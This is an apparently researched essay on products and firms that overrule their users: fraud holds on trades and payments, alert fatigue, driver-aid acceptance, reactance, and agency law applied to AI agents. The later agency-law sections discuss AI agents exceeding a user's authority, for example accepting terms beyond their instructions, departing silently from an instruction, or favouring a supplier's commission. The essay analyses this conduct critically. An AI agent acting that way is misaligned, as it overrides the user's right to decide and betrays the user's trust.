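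In Bloomberg Law, two lawyers who defend financial firms give an example of how a customer could lose money when a firm delays a sale. A 75-year-old who was recently in hospital asks to sell a large holding and make a new caregiver the account's beneficiary. The firm holds the sale, investigates, finds nothing wrong and lifts the hold, but the share price has dropped in the meantime. The lawyers advise firms to document every step, since their defence will depend on whether their suspicion was reasonable. If it was, the customer may bear the loss.

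Firms can also be sued over a hold that looks well founded. Claudine Webb, a widow, sued Fidelity after it froze $1.02 million in her accounts in late 2017 and refused to release the money to a neighbour who held her power of attorney. Fidelity said it suspected the neighbour of exploiting her. InvestmentNews' *Fidelity lawsuit highlights firms’ vulnerability* reports that the neighbour was later arrested and charged with financial exploitation.

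### The proposed ten-day hold

On 13 August 2026, FINRA proposed two rule changes to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve them. According to FINRA (2026), a new Rule 2166 would let firms delay a withdrawal or trade by customers of any age for up to 10 business days if the firms reasonably believe fraud is involved. An amendment to Rule 2165 would raise the limit for older and vulnerable customers from 55 to 145 business days (29 weeks).

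The shorter hold is meant to give the firm a chance to speak to the customer away from the fraudster. In January, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) suggested five business days. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) reports that FINRA doubled this after firms and advocacy groups asked for longer, on the ground that ten days would leave time to investigate and perhaps to meet the customer in person. The brokers' trade association, SIFMA (2026), argued that customers sometimes take more than five days to respond, and that the first conversation may not persuade them. It considered 60 days the most appropriate limit.

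The longer hold is meant for slow investigations. The national association of adult protective services, the agencies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults, told FINRA that financial cases can take more than a year. In FINRA's 2020 survey of firms, about 28% had dealt with matters that took more than 50 business days to resolve, although most matters ended sooner. Under the proposal, a firm could extend a hold past 55 days only if it kept asking the authority for updates, had received no answer, and still reasonably believed that someone was exploiting the customer.

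This last condition oddly keeps the customer's money frozen for longer when an official does not reply. PIABA (2026), an association of investors' lawyers, called the arrangement "an inversion of the principle of customer autonomy". Older people may need the money for daily expenses and have little power to hurry an investigation. The association also said that some firms had already frozen accounts on unreasonable suspicions for more than 55 days, without permission from a regulator or court.

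These lawyers support some holds. They want a firm to have a duty to hold a payment or take other protective action when it reasonably believes a customer is being exploited, and they supported a five-day delay for customers of all ages. They earn their living by suing brokers, so they have an interest in new duties that would give them more grounds to sue. Their objection to longer holds is more credible because it does not obviously serve that interest.

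The American Securities Association, which represents regional firms, also thought 145 days would often be excessive. It suggested partial holds, limited trading restrictions or closer monitoring, according to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026). A partial hold seems the best of these ideas, since a retired person who wants to move $200,000 to a suspicious account could still withdraw $3,000 for rent and food. FINRA's proposal already goes some way towards this by requiring firms that restrict a whole account to let legitimate payments through, such as regular bills.

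Holding a trade carries a risk that holding a bank transfer does not, because the price can move. If a share's annual volatility is 30%, its price typically moves about 6% over 10 trading days and 23% over 145, or about $6,000 and $23,000 for someone trying to sell $100,000 of it. The price may rise as well as fall, so the average loss could be close to zero, but people often sell because they cannot take the risk. FINRA acknowledged that holds could cause investors to miss opportunities and said it was "unable to gauge" the extent.

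SIFMA asked FINRA to exempt firms from reporting customers' complaints about fraud holds. The exemption would make these costs even harder to measure, because it would remove one of the few public signs that a firm was stopping too many genuine transactions. SIFMA had a fair point about individual advisers, who may end up with a complaint on their record for a decision made at head office. FINRA could solve that problem by leaving such complaints off advisers' records, which SIFMA proposed as a fallback, while still counting them against the firm.

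The SEC took comments until 30 September, according to FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval* (2026). FINRA's page for the filing (2026) showed no decision that month. The law gives the SEC up to 240 days from publication to decide, so a decision might not come until spring 2027.

### How cheap is a needless hold?

In the earlier example of a £5,000 payment, the British bank's threshold for a hold was 0.2%, because it stood to lose £2,450 from a scam and only £5 from a needless hold. The threshold that counted everyone's losses was 1%. Ombudsman awards narrow this gap only slightly. If one in 50 customers whose payments are wrongly held complains and receives £200, the bank's average cost for a needless hold rises by £4 and its threshold rises to just under 0.4%.

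A small automatic payment would do more. If the bank owed £20 to every customer whose genuine payment it held, a needless hold would cost it £25, and its threshold would be 25/2,475, or about 1%. The £20 would not cover the £45 that the hold cost the customer in this example, but it would give the bank the right incentive. British broadband companies already run a similar scheme that automatically pays customers roughly £10 for each day a fault goes unrepaired after the first two working days. The main difficulty for banks would be that some people would make odd-looking payments to collect the £20. Limiting compensation to one or two payouts per customer each year would make that hardly worth the trouble.

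Under the present rules, the test is whether the firm's suspicion was reasonable. This protects customers from arbitrary holds but gives the firm little reason to improve a detector that already meets that standard. A bank that halved its false alarms would save very little money, even though its customers would save a great deal of time.

The risks are more evenly balanced for carmakers, because automatic brakes can cause a crash by activating wrongly as well as by failing to activate. The law may even encourage carmakers to make the brakes intervene too little. If the brakes fail to activate, the maker can blame the driver for not watching the road, but it can hardly blame the driver when the car brakes for no reason. Phantom braking that causes no crash still costs the maker little, as the Honda and Nissan cases show. By contrast, false activations on Boeing's aircraft led to two crashes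 and a grounding, which together cost the company more than $20 billion.

These cases differ mainly in what the intervention does when it is wrong. A bank's hold leaves the money in the account, and the customer can usually send it later, whereas MCAS moved an aircraft towards the ground. A car that wouldn't start because its sensors wrongly identified a sober driver as drunk would normally cause only a delay, as the bank's hold does, and the driver could expect an apology at most. But if someone was stranded in a blizzard and hurt as a result, the injury would support a product liability claim, and the carmaker would probably reply that federal law had required the device.

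## What makes people accept or resist being overruled

People seldom get compensation when a product wrongly overrules them, so they mostly complain, switch the feature off or learn to ignore it. Researchers have studied these responses by asking people what they would tolerate and by watching what they do, and the two methods can give very different results. More than 60% of the drivers in IIHS's 2024 survey were open to an audible speeding alert. But *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports that such an alert was on in only 14% of the cars that had one.

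### Reactance

In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the idea of reactance, the urge to win back a threatened freedom. Reactance can lead people to do the forbidden thing, turn against whoever forbade it, or want it more. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) describes an early experiment in which participants rated a record as much more desirable after learning they could not choose it as a gift.

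In January 1972, the Florida county that includes Miami banned detergents containing phosphates, which pollute water. The field study *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory* (Mazis, 1975) compared 76 women in Miami with 45 in Tampa, where phosphates were still legal. The women rated the phosphate detergent they had used most on seven qualities, such as whiteness and stain removal, using an 11-point scale. The average rating was 8.6 in Miami and 8.0 in Tampa.

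That gap is small, and using a poorer substitute may have made the old detergent seem better. A comparison within Miami is more revealing. One manufacturer quickly brought out phosphate-free versions of all its brands, so its customers could keep their brand, while other women had to switch. Both groups rated the banned detergents almost identically, but the 44 women who had to switch gave the phosphate-free products an average of 7.0, compared with 7.9 from the 23 who kept their brand. The forced switch lowered women's opinion of the replacement without raising their opinion of what they had lost. Reactance would explain this, although some women may have distrusted an unfamiliar brand.

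If people resent the replacement itself, a better one should help. In *Rebels for a reason*, Schumpe and Leander (2025) recommend offering people another way to reach the same goal. Santander did this when it suggested a safer way to pay for Facebook Marketplace purchases. Schumpe and Leander also concede that theories of what drives reactance are still largely speculative.

Reactance is also hard to measure. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers usually infer it from a mixture of anger and negative thoughts. By that measure, a driver whose car will not start might seem to resent a loss of freedom when they are actually angry about being late for work. The evidence on wording is more consistent and easy for designers to apply. Messages that use "must" or "should" tend to provoke more resistance than those that use "perhaps" or "possibly".

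### Getting used to a restriction

People may resist a restriction more while they think they might still escape it. Laurin and colleagues told some of 76 students that lower city speed limits would definitely take effect, and others that the limits would take effect if officials voted for them, which was likely. A control group read only that experts thought lower limits would improve safety. Compared with that group, students who thought the limits were certain liked them more, and those who thought they were merely likely liked them less, though the second difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both effects came mainly from frequent drivers. A second study, in which 258 Americans considered a ban on using phones while driving, found a similar pattern. But the laws were hypothetical, and each group had only about 25 to 30 people.

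*Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) found that people resisted rules less once they were in force. It used survey responses from 49,674 people on workplace smoking bans in Europe, American seat-belt laws and Dutch speed limits, along with six experiments on another 4,629 people. In the experiments, half the participants considered a rule that was about to take effect, and the other half considered the same rule as if it had been in force for a year. TUM's *Why people reject new rules* (2025), a summary from Granulo's university, explains that people first think about what they will lose personally and later pay more attention to the benefits for society.

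*Support for a ban on characterizing flavours in cigarettes in the UK* reports the same change in a real case, where approval rose among both smokers and ex-smokers after the ban began. There is therefore good evidence that familiarity influences attitudes to laws. It is less certain that familiarity helps a product that interrupts its user every day. The seat-belt interlock, for instance, was already in millions of cars when Congress abolished the requirement.

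Compulsion also does not always cause measurable reactance. *Turning Restriction Into Change* reports an experiment with about 110 participants in which a mandatory environmental scheme did not provoke significantly stronger feelings of reactance than a voluntary one. A sample that small could easily miss a modest effect.

### Why people ignore alarms

Some of the best field evidence on false alarms comes from hospital software that warns prescribers about drug allergies. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined all 101,492 such alerts at an Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them.

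Most of those overrides were probably sound. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug listed as the patient's allergy, and the rest concerned a related one. In 52% of cases, the patient had already received the drug after staff recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues concluded that the hospital might be able to suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts safely. Suppressing even 52% would remove about 53,000 interruptions a year.

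However, prescribers overrode 98.5% of the alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, close to the 98.9% they overrode for milder ones. Many of the serious alerts may have been false alarms too, but prescribers who were weighing each warning would probably have treated the two kinds more differently. Physicians at the hospital said they often knew when a useless alert was coming and picked a meaningless reason to dismiss it.

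Clinicians are more likely to accept alerts that have been filtered or that use better information. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes primary care practices near Boston that screened out many unimportant warnings about drug interactions. Clinicians there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts, and reviewers judged 68% of a sample of overrides appropriate. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of these 2,361 alerts, with yearly rates between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024.

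Clinicians also seem to have distinguished between the genetic alerts, accepting about 96% when the patient had no record of taking such a painkiller but only 40% when the patient did. In Alabama, a patient's earlier use of the drug made almost no difference to the override rate. The hospitals, drugs and dangers all differed, so accuracy may not be the whole explanation, but one would expect this pattern if frequent false alarms teach people to stop reading alerts.

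In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians, who received both drug alerts and reminders about care such as vaccinations. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

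Seeing more patients made no difference to acceptance, and acceptance of six new reminders did not decline over time, so clinicians were not simply busy or bored with old warnings. Removing repeated warnings would probably help more than giving a familiar one a new colour. The study was observational, so unmeasured differences between clinicians could account for part of the effect. Even so, accuracy has stronger evidence from real behaviour than any other influence on acceptance, because the study examined clinicians' decisions about actual patients.

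### Control over an imperfect algorithm

Even an accurate system makes some mistakes, and people who see them can become reluctant to rely on it. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that most participants relied on an algorithm's forecasts if they knew nothing about its record. Far fewer did so after seeing it make errors, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

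Not everyone resists advice from algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from another person. But the preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement, and experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did. These exceptions matter for products that second-guess their users, because such products compete with the user's own judgement.

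Letting people make small changes to an algorithm's answer can reduce their aversion to using it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 participants to forecast 20 real students' maths test results, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. Participants had different options for using a statistical model, depending on their group, and knew the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

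| Group | What participants could do if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | Use all 20 forecasts as they stood | About a third |
| Small changes | Adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles | About three-quarters |
| Some replacements | Replace up to 10 of the 20 forecasts | About three-quarters |

A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked. People who could make limited changes forecast more accurately than those who faced the all-or-nothing choice, because more of them used the model. In a second study, people found being allowed to adjust forecasts by only 2 percentiles about as attractive as being allowed to adjust them by 10.

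Later experiments have mostly confirmed the result. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) largely reproduced it with online participants. They also found that letting people choose the type of algorithm reduced aversion, but letting them choose which information it used did not. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) also replicated the result, with 280 participants. It tested whether showing people how the model reached its predictions would help, but the effect was smaller than expected and not statistically significant.

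Giving people control therefore has better experimental support than giving them explanations. A review cited in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) also lists a lack of perceived control among five main causes of algorithm aversion. But a sentence telling a customer why the bank has stopped a payment might work better than a diagram of a model's reasoning. The experiments also involved a few dollars and a tool that participants could decline, not a product that overrode them, such as a car that would not start.

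If people are nearly as content with 2 percentiles of control as with 10, a company could win their acceptance by letting them make a token adjustment while keeping the real decision for itself. Satisfaction would then be a poor measure of whether users have enough control.

### Which driver aids people leave on

Cars provide evidence about what people tolerate in daily use. In 2023, Cox and colleagues had observers check vehicles that owners had brought for servicing at ten dealerships around Washington, DC. The observers recorded only systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car.

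| Aid | Vehicles checked | Switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 293 | 93% |
| Lane departure warning or prevention | 2,384 | 87% |
| Speed warning, visual or audible | 1,214 | 70% |
| Audible speed warning, where fitted | 763 | 14% |

Drivers were more willing to let the car brake for them than to let it beep at them for speeding. This is probably partly because automatic brakes seldom activate, while a speed warning may sound several times in one trip. The braking figure covers only the few models that let the driver switch the system off permanently.

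Lane systems used to be much less popular. The Day's *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (2017) reported that they were on in only 51% of 938 vehicles in an earlier IIHS study. Some of the rise is due to the different mixes of makes in the two samples, but use also increased within each of Ford, Honda and Volvo.

Changes in design probably helped. Early lane systems typically beeped whenever a driver crossed a line without signalling, which many drivers do deliberately when changing lanes. Newer ones more often vibrate the steering wheel or steer the car gently back into the lane. In a large field study that Cox and colleagues cite, drivers who could choose between a vibrating seat and a beep preferred the seat by nine to one. In the 2023 observations, the makes that still relied on beeps had the highest share of lane systems switched off. This is weaker evidence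 than the field study because makes differ in many other ways.

How easy a system is to turn off also affects whether drivers leave it on. Lane systems controlled through a settings menu were 15% more likely to be on than those with a simple button. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* had earlier reported that the Volvo XC90, whose system took several steps to disable, had an 86% rate of use, much higher than average. Making a system harder to turn off may be good for safety, but a driver who leaves it on because the menu is tedious has not necessarily accepted it.

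Factory settings may also explain much of the gap between what drivers said about audible speed warnings and what they did. In the survey, 80% would accept a sound at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1 or 2 mph over. On the Mazda and Honda models whose manuals Cox and colleagues checked, the default threshold was the limit itself. At least one Mazda model also came with its warnings off, and only 2% of the Mazdas in the study had the audible alert on. Many drivers may therefore have rejected, or never tried, a more irritating alert than the one they approved in the survey. Selling cars with the sound on but set to 10 mph over the limit would be a fairer test.

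### Which purposes win support

Cass Sunstein, Lucia Reisch and colleagues have surveyed representative samples in countries on several continents about nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. Examples include calorie labels and defaults that people can opt out of. Majorities in most countries supported most health and safety nudges. Support was markedly lower in Japan, Hungary and Denmark, and overwhelming in China and South Korea.

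People were much less willing to accept defaults that took their money, even for charity. In an American survey, Sunstein also found that most people rejected defaults designed to favour a political party or a religion. Sunstein and Reisch concluded that people in most of the democracies they studied approve of a nudge if it fits the interests and values of most citizens and has no illicit purpose.

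Approval tends to fall as measures become more coercive. Diepeveen and colleagues (2013) reviewed 200 studies of attitudes to government action on smoking, alcohol, diet and exercise. Support was highest for the least intrusive measures, for those already in force and for those protecting children. People were less supportive of measures that targeted their own behaviour, just as drivers who didn't wear seat belts disliked the interlock most.

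The evidence is less clear on whether people prefer interventions that protect others to those that protect the user. In surveys by Hagman and colleagues (2015), 952 people in Sweden and the United States found nudges meant to benefit the person being nudged more acceptable than nudges meant to benefit society. But the social examples included organ donation and paying to offset carbon emissions, which ask people to give something up for strangers. Stopping someone from driving drunk instead prevents that person from injuring others. These results therefore do not show that people would put their own protection ahead of preventing harm to third parties.

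These surveys also leave out most of what makes a product's intervention irritating, because respondents can approve of a one-sentence policy in seconds without experiencing a false alarm or a wasted afternoon. Most of the surveys concern governments, so they offer little direct evidence about companies that overrule customers for their own benefit. People's dislike of defaults that take their money suggests that customers would object strongly if they noticed, but this is less well established than the effects of false alarms. The purpose of an intervention probably matters a great deal, but the evidence comes mostly from hypothetical questions.

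### Technology paternalism

Sarah Spiekermann and Frank Pallas raised a more basic objection in 2006, when they warned of "technology paternalism" in a future where ordinary objects would contain computers and act on their own. A machine may enforce its rule automatically and leave no room for discussion, whereas a human official who forbids something can listen to reasons and make an exception. Spiekermann and Pallas therefore argued that people should generally have the last word over the machines around them.

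This is a good default for risks that fall on the user, and it matches the experimental evidence that people value some control. It works much less well for drunk drivers and for victims coached by a fraudster.

Limits that users accept in advance are easier to defend, and some people want them. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered existing customers a savings account that locked their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. About 28% of those offered the account opened one, although it paid no extra interest. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave American smartphone users a tool for setting their own daily limits on certain apps, mainly social media. The tool cut use of those apps by about 16% over 12 weeks.

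The people in these studies made choices that affected their own money or time, so the studies are better evidence that some people want limits than a survey would be. But more than 70% of the bank's customers turned down the restricted account. Because some people choose limits, companies have a reason to offer them in products, but this is only a weak reason to impose them on everyone else.

Even when users choose a limit in advance, they may later want to lift it, which raises the question of which wish should prevail. British online gambling sites compromise by letting customers lower their deposit limit promptly but making them wait at least 24 hours for an increase to take effect. The delay keeps customers from raising the limit in the middle of a losing streak while still leaving the choice to them.

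## How far the law lets an agent interpret instructions

Agency law governs what happens when one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. The agent may fill gaps in an instruction with a reasonable reading of what the principal wants, but may not replace the instruction with one the agent thinks is better. American law does not count software as an agent in this sense, and usually holds the user to whatever the software does. Even so, agency law offers the most detailed standard for judging whether an AI agent has interpreted its user's instructions correctly.

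### What an agent may infer

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the main American rules. Like the Restatement on products liability, they influence courts but do not bind them. The central concept is actual authority, meaning what an agent may do for the principal. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, includes whatever the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. Someone hired to drive a package across the country may therefore buy petrol on the principal's behalf.

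In another of Open Casebook's examples, Paul hires Adam to buy first editions of gaming books. The seller, Paul's enemy from school, adds a clause to the contract that sends any claims over the old bullying to arbitration. Adam may sign an ordinary purchase contract but not this one, since nobody would think that buying a book includes giving up the right to a trial over an unrelated matter. An AI agent that ticks "I agree" under a page of terms could exceed its instructions in the same way.

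Section 2.02 also defines a reasonable reading. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs, however odd it is. Otherwise the agent must read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty.

Section 8.09 requires the agent to stay within this authority and to obey all lawful instructions. An agent who thinks an instruction is foolish can object, or can resign under section 3.10, but cannot quietly do something else. Agency law therefore allows warnings and refusals, but very little of the silent alteration that autocorrect does.

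### When to ask and when to depart

An agent who finds an instruction ambiguous does not always have to ask what it means. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a British merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius, adding that 50 tons more or less did not matter. The agents could get only about 400 tons at his price and shipped that. He refused it, but the House of Lords sided with the agents because the order had two possible meanings and they had honestly adopted one.

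Courts have become less forgiving of agents who guess at unclear instructions since the days when letters to Mauritius took weeks. In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), the English Court of Appeal said that an agent must act reasonably in relying on its own interpretation. If the ambiguity is obvious and there is time, the agent may have to ask, especially now that communication is easy. An AI agent can usually message its user within seconds, which makes guessing harder to excuse. But Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that every request for clarification burdens the principal and makes delegating the task less worthwhile.

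The UK Supreme Court likewise distinguished clear from unclear instructions in *Philipp*, where it treated the bank as its customer's agent.

If circumstances change after the principal gives an instruction, the agent's authority ends under section 3.09 when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. An assistant told to book a flight to a conference should not book it after learning that the conference has been cancelled.

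Departing from the instruction is harder to justify. The previous Restatement, published in 1958, allowed it if an unforeseen situation arose, the agent could not practicably reach the principal, and the agent reasonably believed the act was necessary to prevent substantial loss. English law has a similar rule, which judges apply strictly. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), storms and a strike delayed a load of tomatoes on its way from Jersey to London. Some were already bad, so the railway sold the load locally. The Court of Appeal held the railway liable because it could have asked the owner first.

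### Who bears the loss

An agent who acts on a reasonable reading of the principal's instructions has actual authority even if that reading is wrong. The principal must honour the resulting contract, reimburse the agent and bear any loss. In *Ireland v Livingston*, the merchant had to take the sugar. This is fair to the extent that the principal could have chosen clearer words.

An agent who interprets instructions unreasonably acts without actual authority. The principal may still have to honour the contract under the doctrine of apparent authority, which protects outsiders who reasonably relied on something the principal said or did. A company that appoints someone as its buyer, for example, cannot escape a purchase by revealing that it had privately told the buyer to spend less. The company can then recover its loss from the buyer. If there was no apparent authority either, the principal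 owes nothing and the outsider can sue the agent.

### The cheapest flight

Suppose a traveller tells a human assistant to book "the cheapest flight" from Chicago to Lisbon. The cheapest costs $400 but has an 11-hour overnight layover, while another costs $440 and has a two-hour stop. What the assistant may do depends on what else they know.

| What the assistant knows | $400 flight, overnight layover | $440 flight, short stop |
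|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the instruction | Probably authorised | Probably not authorised |
| The traveller once slept in an airport to save $30 | Authorised | Not authorised |
| The traveller has said "cheapest" never includes overnight layovers | Not authorised | Authorised |
| The layover would make the traveller miss the meeting that is the reason for the trip | Not authorised | Probably authorised if the traveller cannot be reached |

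Literal obedience is therefore right in only some cases. It is wrong in the third row, where the assistant knows what the traveller means by the word, and in the fourth, where the literal reading defeats the purpose of the trip. But the assistant must have notice of the meeting. A human assistant who has never seen the traveller's calendar cannot be expected to know about the meeting, whereas an AI agent with access to the calendar has little excuse for not checking it.

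Asking the user never breaches the instruction, and it usually takes little time. Suppose an assistant must choose between a $400 flight with a layover and a $440 flight without one. A traveller who would pay $150 to avoid the layover is $110 worse off if the assistant books the cheaper flight, while a traveller who doesn't mind the layover loses $40 if it books the more expensive one. If answering a question takes $5 worth of the traveller's time, asking is the best option whenever the chance that the traveller minds the layover is between about 5% and 88%.

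If the traveller is unreachable and fares are about to rise, the threshold formula favours booking the more expensive flight once the chance that the traveller didn't mean the instruction literally exceeds 40/150, or 27%. Agency law is stricter. At 30%, the traveller still most likely meant exactly what they said, so an assistant who books the more expensive flight gets the better result on average but probably exceeds their authority. The traveller's right to decide matters here apart from the money at stake.

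An assistant can often avoid the problem by making a booking the traveller can cancel. American rules require airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours or to allow free cancellation within 24 hours, provided the passenger books at least a week before departure. Where cancellation is free, the assistant can book the $400 flight, immediately tell the traveller about the layover and offer the alternative. This follows the instruction and fits the agent's duty, under section 8.11, to pass on facts the principal would want to know.

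If the assistant books the $440 flight without authority, the traveller will probably have to pay the airline, which had no reason to doubt an assistant holding the traveller's card. The traveller can claim the extra $40 from the assistant, but hardly anyone would pursue such a small sum.

The assistant's motive matters too. If a booking site pays the assistant $15 for selling the more expensive flight, accepting the money without the traveller's informed consent breaches the duty of loyalty, even if the flight is a sensible choice. Kolt quotes Deborah DeMott, the legal scholar who drafted the agency Restatement, as writing that agents may not exploit ambiguities to further their own interests. The same concern applies to an AI agent whose supplier earns commission, and the user is less likely to find out about the commission.

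### Contracts made by software

Most of these rules do not apply directly to an AI agent. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, and Kleinberger's textbook on agency (2011) states that a computer program "cannot be an agent", even when it acts as an intermediary.

American law instead relies on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. The act uses the term "electronic agent", but its drafters explained that they meant a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results. Under section 14, as enacted in Ohio and published by Trellis, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. A traveller therefore cannot escape a booking merely because no human approved it. The drafters foresaw that AI might act autonomously rather than just automatically, and left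 the courts to take account of that.

Section 10 lets people undo some of their own errors. Suppose someone buying tickets on a website types 11 instead of 1, and the site offers no chance to catch or correct the mistake. The buyer can cancel the purchase by promptly notifying the seller, following reasonable instructions for returning the tickets, and not using them. Sellers can avoid this risk by showing a confirmation page, so they have a legal incentive to add one.

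That protection fits AI agents badly. It covers an individual's error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so it probably does not help a user whose own AI agent enters the wrong number. An AI agent may also click through the confirmation page, in which case the seller has provided the safeguard but no human has seen it.

### Unexpected actions

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works to harmonise trade law, approved a model law on contracts made by automated systems, which countries can choose to enact. UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems in its guide to the text as tools "with no independent will or legal personality". Under article 7, the parties can agree on who is responsible for a system's actions. Otherwise the actions count as those of the person who used the system to carry them out, even if the result was unexpected.

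Article 8, which countries may leave out, makes an exception: the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. This exception would not help the traveller with the unwanted layover, because airlines sell such tickets every day and would have no reason to suspect a mistake. It might help if the AI agent had bought 400 seats for a family of four.

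A Singapore case shows how much the second condition can matter. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led its software to make other customers buy ether from a trading firm, B2C2, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades. In 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had no right to cancel them. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known or believed when writing the trading software, and found that the programmer had not known of any mistake. The dissenting judge thought the trades should not stand because any reasonable trader who saw the price would have known at once that something was wrong. Article 8 would make the dissenting view easier to adopt, because it covers what the other party should have known.

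UNCITRAL's text covers only the two parties to the contract. It leaves open whether the user can recover the loss from the company that supplied the system.

The European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers and scholars, is working with UNCITRAL on standard terms that businesses could put in their contracts without waiting for legislation. The draft *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), which the institute has not yet adopted, offers three definitions of an unexpected outcome.

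| An outcome is unexpected if it | If a company's AI agent books an overnight layover |
|---|---|
| falls outside the parameters or purposes set in the contract | Unexpected only if the contract with the seller rules out such bookings |
| was not reasonable for the parties to expect | Probably not unexpected, since such flights are common |
| deviates from the parameters or objectives the user set | Unexpected if the company had set "no overnight layovers" |

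The last definition protects users the most and is the most difficult for sellers, who may be unable to see the settings. The draft also offers four options for what happens after an unexpected outcome. In the simplest, the outcome does not bind the user. In another, the user must object promptly or accept the result. A third lets the user choose whether to keep the deal. When prices move, a user could exploit that choice by keeping an accidental purchase that has risen in value and rejecting one that has fallen. The draft limits this by requiring prompt notice, but in a fast market even an hour may be long enough to profit.

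### Rules for consumers' assistants

In April 2025, the European Law Institute adopted a separate set of model rules for consumers, which are proposals and not law. According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), article 6 requires suppliers of digital assistants to let consumers confirm or object to a contract, although consumers can opt out of this control. Other articles cover conflicts of interest and require suppliers to warn users about traders the suppliers know to be a problem. Article 22 limits the consumer's responsibility when an assistant deviates from reasonable expectations.

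Article 22 protects consumers who cannot inspect or redesign their assistants, but it shifts the loss to someone else. At the webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang worried that this could be unfair to traders who deal with unpredictable assistants. She and Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, both warned that heavy obligations on suppliers could discourage innovation.

The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's consumer regulator, has taken a simpler position on AI agents that businesses use with their customers. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published in March, says that businesses are responsible for what an AI agent does just as they are for what an employee does, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The guidance is not legally binding, as the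 law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but the consumer law behind it is.

One of the regulator's examples is an AI agent that finds customers the cheapest deals. Its results should match the customer's criteria, and the business should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. In the flight example, a service could mislead customers if it left out all flights with overnight layovers without telling them and called the $440 ticket the cheapest. It could avoid this by disclosing the exclusion and letting customers include those flights.

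### Agent, tool or product?

Scholars disagree about whether the law should borrow more from agency law. Kolt argues that it should, because users cannot spell out every contingency, so AI agents must use discretion. In his example, an AI agent is told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, but not which site to use, what to sell or how to market it. Kolt suggests imposing an overriding duty of loyalty to the user and designing AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals so that they ask more often. He concedes that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

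In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), Desai and Riedl object to treating software as an agent at all. They argue that it lacks human agency, and that pretending otherwise could lead to software having legal personality and shielding companies from liability. Air Canada tried a defense like this after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$800.

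The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Desai and Riedl still want designers to use agency law as a guide. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares actual authority to a specification in computer science, a statement of what a program should do. Implied authority then offers a way to handle the gaps that every specification leaves. A company can build software to meet this standard even though the software itself owes no duties.

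The disagreement matters more when someone has to pay.

| How the law treats the AI agent | Who pays for a reasonable misreading | Who pays for an unreasonable one |
|---|---|---|
| As the user's tool | The user | The user, unless the seller should have noticed or the supplier is liable under contract or consumer law |
| As an agent in its own right | The user | In theory the software, which has no money |
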